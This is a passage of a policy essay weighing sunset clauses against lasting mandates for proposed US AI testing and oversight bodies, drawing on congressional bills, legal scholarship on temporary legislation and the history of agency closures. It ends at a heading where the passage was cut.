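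The 2032 date applies only to the authorization of appropriations and does not end the center itself. The center would face some pressure to return to Congress that year, but it would not have to close if Congress was late in renewing the authorization.

The committee spent more effort on the amount of funding than on the dates. Obernolte called $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, the figure in his draft with Trahan. He then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much the center would need. The chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure and promised to work on it later. For much the same reason, Obernolte withdrew another amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire.

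As they stood, the draft would authorize $300 million over three years and the committee's bill $120 million over six. A legislature that is unsure how an agency will turn out can limit its life or its budget. Here the draft sets the shorter life, while the committee's bill sets the smaller budget. For a testing center, the budget may matter more at first. Six years at $20 million a year would give the center time to build a record but perhaps not the staff to do the work, and Obernolte himself thought it would have too many responsibilities for the money.

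### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte introduced a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Trahan again joined Obernolte, along with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The bill, H.R. 9925, is called the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. It does not include the three-year limit.

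The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no sunset clause for its oversight system as a whole. The duties to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire auditors would last until Congress repealed them, as would the limits on state laws. Only the bill's emergency orders against dangerous models would expire automatically.

The FRONTIER Act also moves the powers from the center and its director, who hold them in the June draft, to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. It does not mention the center. If Congress passed this bill alone, the United States would have a permanent AI regulator in the Commerce Department and a testing center that still had no statute. The committee's separate CAISI bill would fill that gap, but it could fail even if the FRONTIER Act passed.

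Several of the timing problems in the June draft are gone. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing auditors. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would not need a licensed auditor until a year after the first auditor with room for clients is licensed. Government delays alone could no longer put these developers in violation of the law.

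That fix would work badly with a three-year limit. Suppose the law had the same enactment date and the first auditor was licensed in September 2027. The largest developers would have to hire an auditor by September 2028. Auditors would then have to report at least every six months, so the first reports might not arrive until March 2029 and the second until September. A law that expired in December 2029 would have produced two reports per company. It would have been hard for the sponsors to give auditors and developers a realistic start date, keep the three-year end date, and still learn much before the law expired.

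This may be why the sponsors dropped the end date, though the bill gives no reason. The bargain over state laws may also explain it. The June draft would have blocked any state law aimed specifically at the development of AI models, but only for three years. The July bill is narrower but would apply indefinitely, blocking new state requirements for developers on safety disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. If the sponsors first wanted an end date mainly to make broad preemption acceptable, they would have needed it less once the preemption was narrower.

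An AI law can thus include an end date for reasons that have little to do with the agency. The June draft would have closed the center on the day the preemption clause expired. Legislators who wanted to renew only one would have had to negotiate over both.

### Where the bills stand

By September none of this was close to becoming law. The House had referred H.R. 9925 to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day Obernolte introduced it. Seven weeks later, LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no further action. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted the committee to take it up in September and add rules on keeping AI systems contained.

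On September 16, Brett Guthrie, the chairman of Energy and Commerce, would not commit to a date for a committee vote on a bipartisan proposal for AI guardrails. He said the vote might not come until the next year, according to Mark (2026), in *No AI regulation until next year*. The proposal was probably the FRONTIER Act or the draft behind it. The committees had approved eleven other AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

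Bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire. If Congress waited until next year, the sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act with a new number, and the Science Committee's unanimous vote on CAISI would no longer count.

An AI center could get its statute more quickly through a defense authorization act, which Congress passes almost every year and to which members often attach other bills. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, the law to which the June draft would add the center's section, passed this way. The center's end date could be a small detail in the negotiations. Negotiators would have three versions from the same sponsor to choose from, and their choice would determine whether the center had to return to Congress in three years or could stay open indefinitely.

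### Other AI bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Ministers set it up inside a government department without an act of Parliament, so, like CAISI, it started with no statutory end date. Its budget is much larger than CAISI's, which suggests that political support can matter more to such a body than its legal form, at least while that support lasts.

Utah did the opposite. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy by statute, in an act due to expire after a year. In 2025 legislators kept the office open by moving the date to July 2027. They had to make that first decision before the office had completed a full year of work, an even shorter trial than the June draft would give the federal center, so they can hardly have had much evidence of how well the office was doing.

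In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly agreed to set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI. The UN must choose members again when their three-year terms end, but the panel does not need a new founding resolution. This gives governments a regular chance to change the members without putting the panel itself at risk.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence closed on schedule in October 2021. Congress had created it in the defense authorization act for 2019 to study what AI meant for US security, and it delivered its final report in March 2021.

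| Body | Who created or would create it | What is limited in time |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, as it exists now | The executive | Nothing in statute |
| Center in the Great American AI Act draft | Congress | The center itself, for three years |
| Center in the House Science bill | Congress | Authorized funding, through fiscal year 2032 |
| Oversight system in the FRONTIER Act | Congress | Emergency orders only |
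| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers | Nothing in statute when founded |
| Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | State legislature | The office, until July 2027 under the 2025 extension |
| UN scientific panel on AI | General Assembly | Members' terms, three years |
| National Security Commission on AI | Congress | The commission, which closed in October 2021 |

The commission's closure is a poor guide to how CAISI should end. The commission had one large report to write, so closing it afterward left no regular work undone. It also had about seven months between the report and its closure, enough time to explain its recommendations and hand over its papers. The June draft would give CAISI no such period, even though the center would have audits under way and new models arriving.

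## The case for letting powers lapse unless renewed

Supporters of automatic expiry think that people who want a public body to keep its powers should have to win the argument for those powers more than once. Not all of them want smaller government. One of the idea's early champions ran a New Deal regulator, and the political scientist who inspired the modern sunset movement said he had never meant to shrink the state.

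### From Jefferson to the first state laws

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 6, 1789, Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living, so no generation can bind the next. He used a French mortality table to work out how long a law could rest on the consent of the people who made it. In a society with 23,994 births a year, 348,417 people would be over 21 at any moment, and half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that every constitution and every law then expires, and that enforcing it any longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

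Jefferson expected someone to object that the living could simply repeal an old law. He wrote that repeal would be just as good if the majority could always get its way. But representation was unequal, factions took over public councils, bribery corrupted them, and every proposal ran into various checks. He concluded that a law with a time limit was "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal".

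In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison replied that most property rights depend on laws. If those laws kept expiring, property would lose value as each expiry date approached, and people would fight over what should replace the laws. He preferred to infer consent from the absence of dissent. He still thought the principle useful in some cases, as a "salutary curb" on the burdens one generation leaves to another.

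Madison had already proposed an end date for one law, the Impost Act, which set import duties, and the First Congress accepted his proposal, according to Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007). Elbridge Gerry argued in the same debate that without an end date the president or a single chamber could block repeal. Temporary laws were familiar by then, and most colonial legislatures had committees to report on which ones needed renewing. The Constitution also limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended that limit in the *Federalist Papers* because it would make legislators vote in public on whether to keep an army and give the opposition a regular chance to raise the alarm.

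Early sunset clauses did not always lead lawmakers to reconsider a law. The Sedition Act of 1798 expired as John Adams left the presidency, and according to a Mercatus Center history of sunset laws, nobody intended to renew it.

William O. Douglas, who joined the staff of the new Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934 and later became its chairman and then a Supreme Court justice, repeatedly urged President Franklin Roosevelt to write a ten-year limit into the charter of every agency he created. Douglas wrote in his autobiography, quoted in Deccan Herald's *How past failures to rein in US federal sprawl led to DOGE*, that after ten years an agency was "likely to become a prisoner of bureaucracy". Roosevelt would "roar with delight" at the suggestion but never acted on it.

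The modern sunset movement began with Theodore Lowi, a political scientist who proposed a "tenure of statutes" act in his 1969 book *The End of Liberalism*. The reform group Common Cause took up the proposal and renamed it sunset legislation. Forty years later, Lowi complained in *Lowi's Intent and the Origin of Sunset* that the idea had "lost substance as it became popular". The reformers wanted efficiency and short-lived programs, while Lowi wanted Congress to write clearer laws and thought that about ten years of using a statute would show how to revise it.

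Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and half the states eventually followed. Jimmy Carter promised similar federal laws in his presidential campaign that year. A supporter of a federal sunset bill told the Senate in 1977, according to the Congressional Record, that Congress had left oversight to be done "in a hit-or-miss fashion". Congress never passed a general sunset law, and many states lost enthusiasm once they found the reviews expensive and the benefits uncertain.

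### Who has to find the votes

Repealing a law and renewing one take the same steps in Congress, so an end date matters most when the two chambers and the president disagree. Suppose that in 2029 the House and the president want to close an AI testing center and the Senate wants to keep it. The Senate can save a center with a permanent mandate by not passing the repeal bill, but if the mandate is about to expire, the House can close the center by not passing the renewal bill. Supporters of sunset clauses think closing the center is the fairer outcome, because a body with power over others should need continuing agreement.

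Gersen separates the effort of passing a law from the effort of keeping it. Supporters of a permanent law have a hard fight at the start, but afterward they only have to block repeal. A temporary law is probably easier to pass, but its supporters have to find the votes again when it expires. Gersen sees no general reason to think that either kind takes more effort in total. An end date moves some of the effort to a later legislature and makes it harder for that legislature to put the subject off. In 1992, expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 percent of congressional committee chairs.

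Requiring renewal helps with laws that have outlasted the legislators who voted for them. The Cato Institute's *Nondelegation Delegators* points out that agencies in 2020 could be making rules under statutes 30, 40 or 50 years old. When the Federal Communications Commission first tried to adopt rules for an open internet, it relied on a law from 1934. An AI regulator with a permanent mandate could likewise end up applying a 2026 statute to machines that its drafters never imagined.

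But inertia can also end a law that most people want to keep. Madison saw in 1790 that the obstacles to repeal also hinder renewal. If factions and bribery can protect a bad law from repeal, they can also block the renewal of a good one. The argument from inertia therefore holds only if keeping a power too long does more harm than losing it too soon, which defenders of permanent mandates dispute.

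Temporary laws can also develop inertia. In *Unintended Legislative Inertia*, Eyal-Cohen (2021) describes a large public subsidy that began as a local fix for a temporary problem and became so entrenched through repeated extensions that it was exceedingly difficult to repeal. An AI body might become entrenched in the same way once developers had scheduled releases around its tests and auditors depended on its licenses. Its supporters would still formally have to justify renewal, but by then they would be numerous and well organized.

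### What a later legislature knows

Legislators who create an AI agency in 2026 have to guess what models will be able to do in 2029, but their successors will know. Gersen compares temporary laws to venture capital, where investors release money in stages and can stop funding at each one. He thinks legislatures should generally prefer temporary laws when responding to newly recognized risks.

Part of his reasoning is psychological. People tend to overestimate recent, vivid dangers, and politicians find it hard to resist demands for action. A temporary law lets them act while the public is frightened without making a long-term commitment. An end date may also encourage companies to be honest. AI developers know more about their models than Congress does, but they have a reason not to mislead it now if they will need something from it again in three years.

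Gersen's case study only partly supports him. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers asked the government to share the losses from future attacks, and Congress agreed to do so for three years. Industry witnesses told Congress that terrorism was uniquely hard to insure, unlike natural disasters. In fact, about 300 insurance firms had formed a coalition in the 1980s to seek federal help with natural disasters, and the industry had backed bills for it in three Congresses since, so the prospect of a renewal vote had not made the witnesses candid. Congress later renewed the program on somewhat stricter terms, with another end date.

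Gersen acknowledges that the public may also underestimate a new risk before it becomes apparent. If an AI agency's term ended after three quiet years, legislators would vote on renewing it when concern was low, perhaps partly because the agency had done its job.

Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, doubts that sunset provisions tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Legislators can ignore what they learn. Congress, for example, extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on employers.

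Legislators may also vote on renewal for reasons other than the agency's record. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models renewal and finds that it depends on how acceptable key legislators find the permanent policy that would return if the temporary law lapsed. This matters for the June draft because its testing center and its limits on state AI laws would expire together. A legislator who wanted to avoid a return to fifty sets of state rules might vote to renew both even if the center had done poorly, while one who wanted states to be free to regulate again might let a good center close.

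### Treating an AI law as an experiment

A legislature can also use a temporary law to test a policy. It could require audits of AI developers for three years, look at the results and then decide whether to make the audits permanent. This works only if people behave roughly as they would under a permanent law, and Gersen warns that they may not. When a law grants a benefit, people may rush to use it before it ends. When it requires costly changes, they may do as little as possible and wait for it to expire.

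Under the June draft, private auditors would have to hire scarce experts and win a license to enter a market that might soon disappear, so some firms would probably stay out. Congress might then see few auditors and weak audits and conclude that the system did not work, even though the end date had caused much of the weakness. Gersen notes the irony that legislators may end a temporary law precisely when they should extend it.

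He expects temporary laws to be more informative when they don't change private incentives and only allow time for outside research. By that standard, a center that tests models with their developers' consent suits a trial period better than compulsory audits do, because its usefulness depends less on whether companies expect it to last.

A temporary law may have lasting effects even if nobody renews it. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2013), in *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, propose temporary law as a new kind of nudge, the behavioral economists' term for steering people toward a choice without forcing it on them. During three years of compulsory audits, insurers and large customers might get used to asking for them. If they kept asking after the law expired, Congress would have less need to renew it. This supports trying a temporary audit rule, but it gives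 less support to closing a testing center, since customers are unlikely to run a government laboratory's tests themselves.

### Capture and the growth of the mission

An agency can drift from its original purpose by coming to serve the industry it regulates, which political scientists call capture, or by taking on tasks that nobody voted for. Douglas worried about an agency's bureaucracy, while Lowi worried that vague laws leave officials and interest groups to bargain over what the rules mean, which favors groups with money and good organization. An end date lets the legislature correct the drift without assembling a majority for repeal.

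Letting powers lapse may also make capturing an agency less worthwhile. Suppose a favorable rule is worth $10 million a year to an AI company, and the company values each year's benefit at 90 percent of the previous year's. In Gersen's model, a benefit of *v* a year that lasts forever is worth *v*/(1 − *δ*) today, where *δ* is the discount factor, here 0.9, so a permanent rule would be worth $100 million. A rule that lasted only three years would be worth $10 million plus $9 million plus $8.1 million, or $27.1 million, so the company should be willing to spend much less to get it.

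The saving shrinks if the company expects renewal, and a temporary rule whose renewal seemed certain and free would be worth as much to it as a permanent one. Gersen adds that temporary laws, being cheaper to lobby for, may attract smaller interest groups that could not have afforded to lobby for a permanent one. Every renewal also gives legislators another chance to seek contributions from the companies affected. AI developers large enough to need oversight can easily afford to lobby every three years, probably more easily than opposing civil society groups can.

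Renewal also doesn't necessarily keep an agency's mission small. The subsidy in Eyal-Cohen's study grew in scope and size. A renewal bill that must pass by a deadline is an attractive place to add new duties, so a center that starts with 27 duties could easily end up with more.

An agency may also spend its last year campaigning to survive. Congress created the Federal Energy Administration in 1974 with an end date of June 30, 1976, then extended it to the end of 1977. Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (1976) describes the agency's tactics for staying open, which the magazine expected every threatened agency to copy. One was what it called the standing army principle, that a country should keep its forces ready instead of raising them when war comes. An AI testing center could reasonably make the same argument for keeping its experts together, because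 a team that can examine an advanced model is hard to assemble in an emergency. Legislators would find the argument hard to judge because a useless agency would make it too.

### Winning votes for a new body

Opponents of a new agency may accept it for three years if they get another chance to stop it. Its supporters may accept the risk that it will expire because they expect a good record to win it more support. A study of the 110th Congress by Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel suggested that bills with sunset clauses were more likely to pass.

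Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested whether a sunset clause changes people's minds about a law. They randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read about a proposed law on drug overdoses or on the health of people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. The law had a liberal, conservative or neutral slant, and it had no end date, a fixed one, or one that depended on an evaluation.

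Underhill and Ayres surveyed ordinary adults in the fall of 2019, when Republicans held the White House, and found that end dates did not increase support for laws overall. End dates made liberals more willing to support conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect because one side compromises and gets nothing in return. Legislators bargaining over a real bill may behave differently.

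If the pattern did carry over to Congress, it would be a problem for supporters of AI oversight, because an end date might persuade liberals to accept limits on state AI laws without persuading many conservatives to accept a new regulator. The June draft had a sponsor from each party and end dates on both its main bargains, yet Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported ten days after the draft's release that industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed it. The end dates had not secured these groups' support, though they may have had other reasons for opposing the draft.

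An end date can also help a bill pass by hiding its cost. The 2017 US tax cuts were projected to cost $1.5 trillion over ten years, compared with $2.2 trillion if none of their provisions had expired. Critics said Congress would probably extend the cuts before they ran out. A three-year AI center would similarly look cheaper than a permanent one, even if its sponsors intended to renew it.

### Definitions that go out of date

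The most specific argument for sunset clauses in AI law is that technical definitions age quickly. Legislators have often used the amount of computation that went into training to decide which models are powerful enough to regulate. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made developers report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, uses the same number to define a frontier model.

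A fixed computing threshold stops tracking danger once developers can reach the same level of ability with less computation. Suppose the computation required falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a model as capable as one that originally needed 10²⁶ operations would need only a twenty-seventh of that, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴. That is far below the threshold, so the law would no longer cover the model. Meanwhile, as computing became cheaper, the law might cover more companies whose models nobody considered unusual anymore.

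The FRONTIER Act's audit rule uses money instead, but this does not solve the problem because a smaller company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model would escape the audits.

An outdated definition can be amended without closing the agency that applies it. Biden's order required the Commerce Secretary to set the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and the threshold of 10²⁶ operations applied only until the Secretary did so. SB 53 requires a state department to review its definitions every year and recommend changes. Supporters of sunset clauses can reply that a legislature may ignore recommendations for years, but ignoring an expiry date has consequences. That is a good reason to put an end date on the definition, but putting one on the whole agency would risk losing the staff who best know how to write a new definition.

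Lowi's argument for revising entire statutes goes further. A bad threshold may be a sign of a deeper mistake that amending one number would not fix. For example, the law might focus on testing models before release when most of the danger comes from what users add to them later. But Lowi had in mind a revision based on about ten years of experience, and the June draft would give Congress less than two years of audits to learn from.

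### Secrets and power over releases

Some AI oversight bodies would have powers unusual enough to need a stronger justification. A testing center may see a company's unreleased models and trade secrets, and a regulator that can delay a release can cost a developer a lot of money. The public cannot easily check how well these bodies use their powers, because much of the evidence has to stay confidential. Supporters of expiry can borrow Hamilton's argument about the army, that legislators should have to vote regularly on whether to keep a power that is dangerous and hard to watch.

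The same secrecy makes the vote harder to get right. Legislators may have to choose between the agency's account of its work and the companies' complaints about it, without being able to show voters the evidence for either. A developer that had received a damaging test result would also have a strong interest in the agency lapsing. Congress could hold closed hearings or appoint an independent inspector, but it could do the same for a permanent agency.

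Hamilton's example also supports a milder measure than closing the agency. The Constitution limits the army's funding to two years, but the army still exists in law when the money runs out. As Gersen points out, annual appropriations already work much like temporary legislation for about a third of the federal budget. An AI center that depended on them would have to ask Congress for money every year, even with a permanent mandate. Congress would be under less pressure to examine the center's powers than it would be with an expiry date, since it can fund an agency without looking closely at what the agency does. A center that could fund itself with fees from the companies it tested would not have to make even that yearly request, so the case for an end date is stronger there.

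## The case for a mandate that lasts until it is repealed

Defenders of lasting mandates accept that some agencies should close, but they think closing one should require a new law, so that a legislature cannot lose a useful agency just by running out of time. Kysar, a law professor, calls laws without an end date "lasting" because they need not be permanent. Congress can repeal or amend them when it learns something new. In 1993, for example, it wrote into law a ban on travel to the United States by foreigners with HIV. It lifted the ban in 2008, after scientists had come to agree that such travel posed no health risk, though a supporter of sunset clauses might object that 15 years is a long time to wait.

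Ideally, a law would expire when it starts to do more harm than good, but legislators have to set its end date when they pass it. Nobody in 2026 can say in which year testing advanced AI models will stop being worthwhile, and the June draft doesn't explain why it would be 2029.

Expiry also restores the earlier law, even if hardly anyone wants it. Kysar gives the example of a temporary repeal of the US estate tax. Suppose most members of Congress want to tax only estates above $3.5 million, but opponents block the bill. When the repeal expires, the old threshold of $1 million returns, although the majority would rather have kept the repeal. Similarly, most legislators might want an AI testing center with narrower powers, fail to agree in time on which powers to remove, and end up with no center.

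Repeated renewal can also be profitable for the people who control it. Congress extended a research tax credit for nearly three decades, typically a year at a time. When an aide asked a member of Congress why such tax breaks were not permanent, the member replied, "I'd lose all my friends!" When President Obama proposed making the research credit permanent, Senate Republicans asked for another extension instead.

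Kysar disagrees that a frightened public's demand for too much regulation is a reason to make laws on new risks temporary. People also get used to a hazard once it is part of daily life, and then see the rule against it as the threat. Lawmakers fought for decades to regulate lead, asbestos and cigarettes. By 2029 many voters may depend on AI at work and worry more about losing it than about the harm it might do.

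Her presumption against end dates is weaker for emergencies and experiments. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, find her case compelling for taxes but think she applies it too broadly. Their objection matters for AI agencies because companies with a tax break lobby to renew it, while companies that an AI agency inspects may want it to expire. The history of tax breaks therefore shows how lucrative renewals can be, but not that a useful AI agency would lapse.

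### The Cato Institute's objection

In June 2026, the Cato Institute reviewed the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* and wrote that "perhaps the greatest concern" was that most of the system would end after three years. Cato is a libertarian think tank that is usually wary of regulators, and its complaint about agencies that rely on decades-old statutes helped the case for end dates. But it warned that the draft, which was supposed to guide the industry for years to come, would make the rules depend on "volatile political winds", and that any progress could be lost if Congress did not renew them.

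Cato was considering what companies would face without such a law. On June 12 the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, and the order was so hard to apply that the company withdrew the models for all customers. Cato called the process behind the order ad hoc and preferred published requirements that a company could meet in advance. If the draft became law and then expired, officials might issue such orders again, so even a company that dislikes regulation could have reason to want the rules to last.

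Cato supported the agency with reservations. It liked the testing center mainly as a base for voluntary cooperation, and it worried that the industry might capture the system for licensing auditors. The three-year limit also applied to the preemption of state laws, which Cato expected to reduce the cost of conflicting rules, so its objection to the limit was partly a defense of preemption.

### The campaign for a statute

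Others had wanted to give the center a firmer legal basis since 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. Donald Trump's promise to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI had put the institute's future in doubt. In the last weeks of that Congress, Republicans and Democrats in both chambers tried to pass a bill to make the institute permanent, with support from the technology industry, as NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* reported, but the bill did not pass.

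In March 2025, Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* urged Congress to authorize the institute permanently and staff it with well-paid, nonpartisan experts. The article argued that companies rushing to release a model may neglect its dangers, and that business customers need reliable information before they build on it. The government is also best placed to bring companies and researchers together to agree on how to measure risk.

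Representative Obernolte had promised a month earlier to reintroduce a bill giving the institute a basis in law. His June 2026 draft would have done so for only three years. His narrower CAISI bill, which sets no end date for the center, is closer to what Brookings asked for.

### What an end date does before it arrives

Companies may wait out a temporary rule, as Gersen warned, and the shorter the term, the more they gain from each delay. Suppose a developer spends 18 months asking for more time, disputing what auditors may see and then going to court. It has avoided half of a three-year mandate, but only 6 percent of a 25-year one. The agency, short of time, may accept a weak settlement. This tactic is less attractive if the developer expects renewal, and open stalling could persuade Congress that the agency needs longer.

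An end date can also make an agency more cautious about whom it offends. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) describes how the Bureau of Agricultural Economics annoyed members of Congress with its forecasts of cotton prices and angered Southern conservatives with a community survey in Mississippi that touched on race. When the Eisenhower administration took office, its agriculture secretary closed the bureau and gave its work to two other services.

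The bureau had several enemies, and the secretary could close it without an end date, but he had to act, and everyone could see who had done it. If the bureau's mandate had been about to expire, a committee chair could have closed it by never scheduling a renewal vote. The staff of an AI center in its last year would know which legislators controlled the renewal and which developers those legislators listened to, and they might soften a report without anyone asking them to.

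A body that should act only occasionally can look useless at a renewal hearing. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) discusses a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major computer intrusions. Greene, who led the team that drafted the order creating the board, argues that such a board should not look for cases just to appear active. Its support staff could spend quiet periods studying trends and checking whether anyone had followed its earlier recommendations. A board due for renewal after a quiet year would be tempted to open a weak investigation anyway.

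An end date may also make it harder to recruit and keep staff. A center due to close in December 2029 could promise only a year's work to someone it hired in December 2028, and AI companies can usually pay more. The staff who can most easily find other jobs may leave first, well before Congress decides whether to renew the center. There is little direct evidence of how many specialists an end date would deter. Some engineers change jobs every few years anyway and might like to work briefly in government, but the people who design tests and keep them running for years are probably harder to replace.

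Continuity matters because much of the value of testing comes from comparison. In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet alongside its predecessor and two OpenAI models. The next month it compared OpenAI's o1 with those four models. According to Brookings, the first test found that Claude had improved in every area tested, and the second gave mixed results. The institute's parent agency has tested facial recognition programs in a similar way since 2017. A three-year mandate that started then would have ended in 2020, cutting short a public record that now covers nine years. Another laboratory could continue such a record if it received the data and test questions, but developers may have shared some of that material only with the original body.

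### Comparing two mistakes

A legislature that does nothing can err by letting a useful body lapse or a useless one survive. Congress often fails to act even on prominent subjects. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills even though AI safety dominated technology policy that month.

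Let *q* be the chance that the body is still useful when its term would end. If it is useful, let *a* be the chance that the legislature fails to renew it, at a cost of *L*. If it is useless, let *b* be the chance that the legislature fails to repeal a lasting mandate, at a cost of *S*. Lapse by default is then the better rule only if

*q* × *a* × *L* < (1 − *q*) × *b* × *S*

The left side is the expected harm from losing a useful body, and the right side is the expected harm from keeping a useless one. The table uses invented numbers for two kinds of body.

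| | Advisory panel | Body that can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is still useful (*q*) | 40% | 80% |
| Chance that a useful body lapses through inaction (*a*) | 30% | 20% |
| Cost of losing it (*L*) | $10 million | $2 billion |
| **Expected cost with an end date** | **$1.2 million** | **$320 million** |
| Chance that a useless body survives through inaction (*b*) | 80% | 80% |
| Cost of keeping it (*S*) | $25 million | $1.25 billion |
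| **Expected cost without an end date** | **$12 million** | **$200 million** |

The panel costs $5 million a year, and under the table's assumptions a useless one would survive for five years. Losing a useful panel does limited damage because the government can ask someone else for advice. An end date is clearly better here, and would be even if losing the panel did five times as much damage.

The second body resembles one that Congress has considered. In July 2026 a Democrat and a Republican proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order large companies to shut down, suspend or slow dangerous models, according to *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Suppose such a power lapsed for a year, with a 1 percent chance that year of a $200 billion disaster that the power would have prevented. The expected loss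 would be $2 billion. If the body were useless, keeping it would cost $250 million a year in salaries and needless delays, again for five years, or $1.25 billion in total, so a lasting mandate is the better choice in this example.

That second result depends heavily on its assumptions. Lapse by default would be better if the chance of a disaster during the gap were half a percent, which would reduce the expected cost of an end date to $160 million. It would also be better if needless orders doubled the yearly cost of a bad regulator to $500 million. A power to stop releases raises the cost of both a gap in authority and a bad regulator, so strong powers alone do not justify a lasting mandate.

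A mandate that lasts until it is repealed is easier to defend when losing the body would be dangerous and its mistakes would do little harm. A testing center that cannot compel anyone may come close to meeting both conditions. Keeping a useless center would waste public money and some of developers' time, but if a useful one closed, nobody in government might notice a dangerous model before its release. This comparison leaves out any benefit from making legislators review the body, which would favor an end date if the reviews were good.

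### Permanent agencies also close

A lasting mandate does more harm the longer useless agencies survive. Lowi, whose work inspired the sunset movement, wrote that the longer agencies last, the more likely they are to continue. A 1976 study by Herbert Kaufman seemed to support this, finding that only 27 of 421 agencies had closed. But according to Lewis, Kaufman's sample left out agencies that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, which biased it toward durable ones.

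Lewis traced 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 of them, or 59 percent, had closed by the end of that period. He gives the share as 62 percent, but *Bureaucratic Deaths*, in The Wilson Quarterly, has the correct figure. A legislature that creates an agency without an end date is therefore far from certain to keep it forever.

The figure needs some care because Lewis counted an agency as closed if it changed its name, location and functions together, even when its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere. For example, Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 but gave its remaining duties to a new board. Some agencies in the sample were also temporary by design. Lewis left out advisory commissions and research bodies, so the study provides little direct evidence about an AI review panel, and perhaps not much about a testing center.

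He also found that closures were linked to party politics. An agency's risk of closure in a given year was about 67 percent higher when the president came from a different party than the one in office when the agency began. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress as when control was divided. A hostile president may be right that an agency is useless, but a difference in party is poor evidence of it. These findings show that agencies do die, but also that a lasting mandate protects a good agency less than its supporters might hope.

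In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found that the risk of closure does not simply fall as an agency ages. They argue that this is because politicians close an agency only after they have learned enough about it. If so, a legislature can gather evidence and act on it without a fixed expiry date, although it may take longer than supporters of sunset clauses would like.

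### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Lewis also found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action. The board that Greene helped design shows how vulnerable the second kind can be. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, loosely modeling it on the agency that investigates transport accidents. It completed three reviews, the most important of which examined how Chinese hackers had stolen tens of thousands of emails from US officials' Microsoft accounts. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and criticized its security culture. The company's chief executive then told all staff to put security first.

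The board next began to investigate a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon, which had broken into the networks of at least nine telecommunications companies, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The board had not finished its review when, on January 20, 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, the acting secretary of homeland security dismissed every member of the department's advisory committees. The dismissal memo, quoted in Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against 'misuse of resources'* (2025), took effect immediately.

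In May a group of senators asked the department to appoint new members quickly, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025). By September 2025 the department had appointed none, Greene reports, and the board had nobody to do its work even though Biden's order establishing it was still in force.

A statute would have made it harder to close the board, but it might not have prevented the dismissals. Congress would also have had to limit the reasons for removing members and specify what happens if the administration leaves seats empty. The Federal Election Commission was created by statute and still lacks a quorum. Greene also says a review board needs independence from other agencies. During the Salt Typhoon response, companies worried that the federal cyber-defense agency, through which the board reported, would pass on what they had told it in confidence.

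By late 2026 members of Congress were trying to create similar bodies by law. In September Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A separate bipartisan bill in November would create a review board for both cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Congress was still considering bills for a new board 22 months after one memo emptied the old one.

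## Designs in between: forced review, renewal by silence and expiring orders

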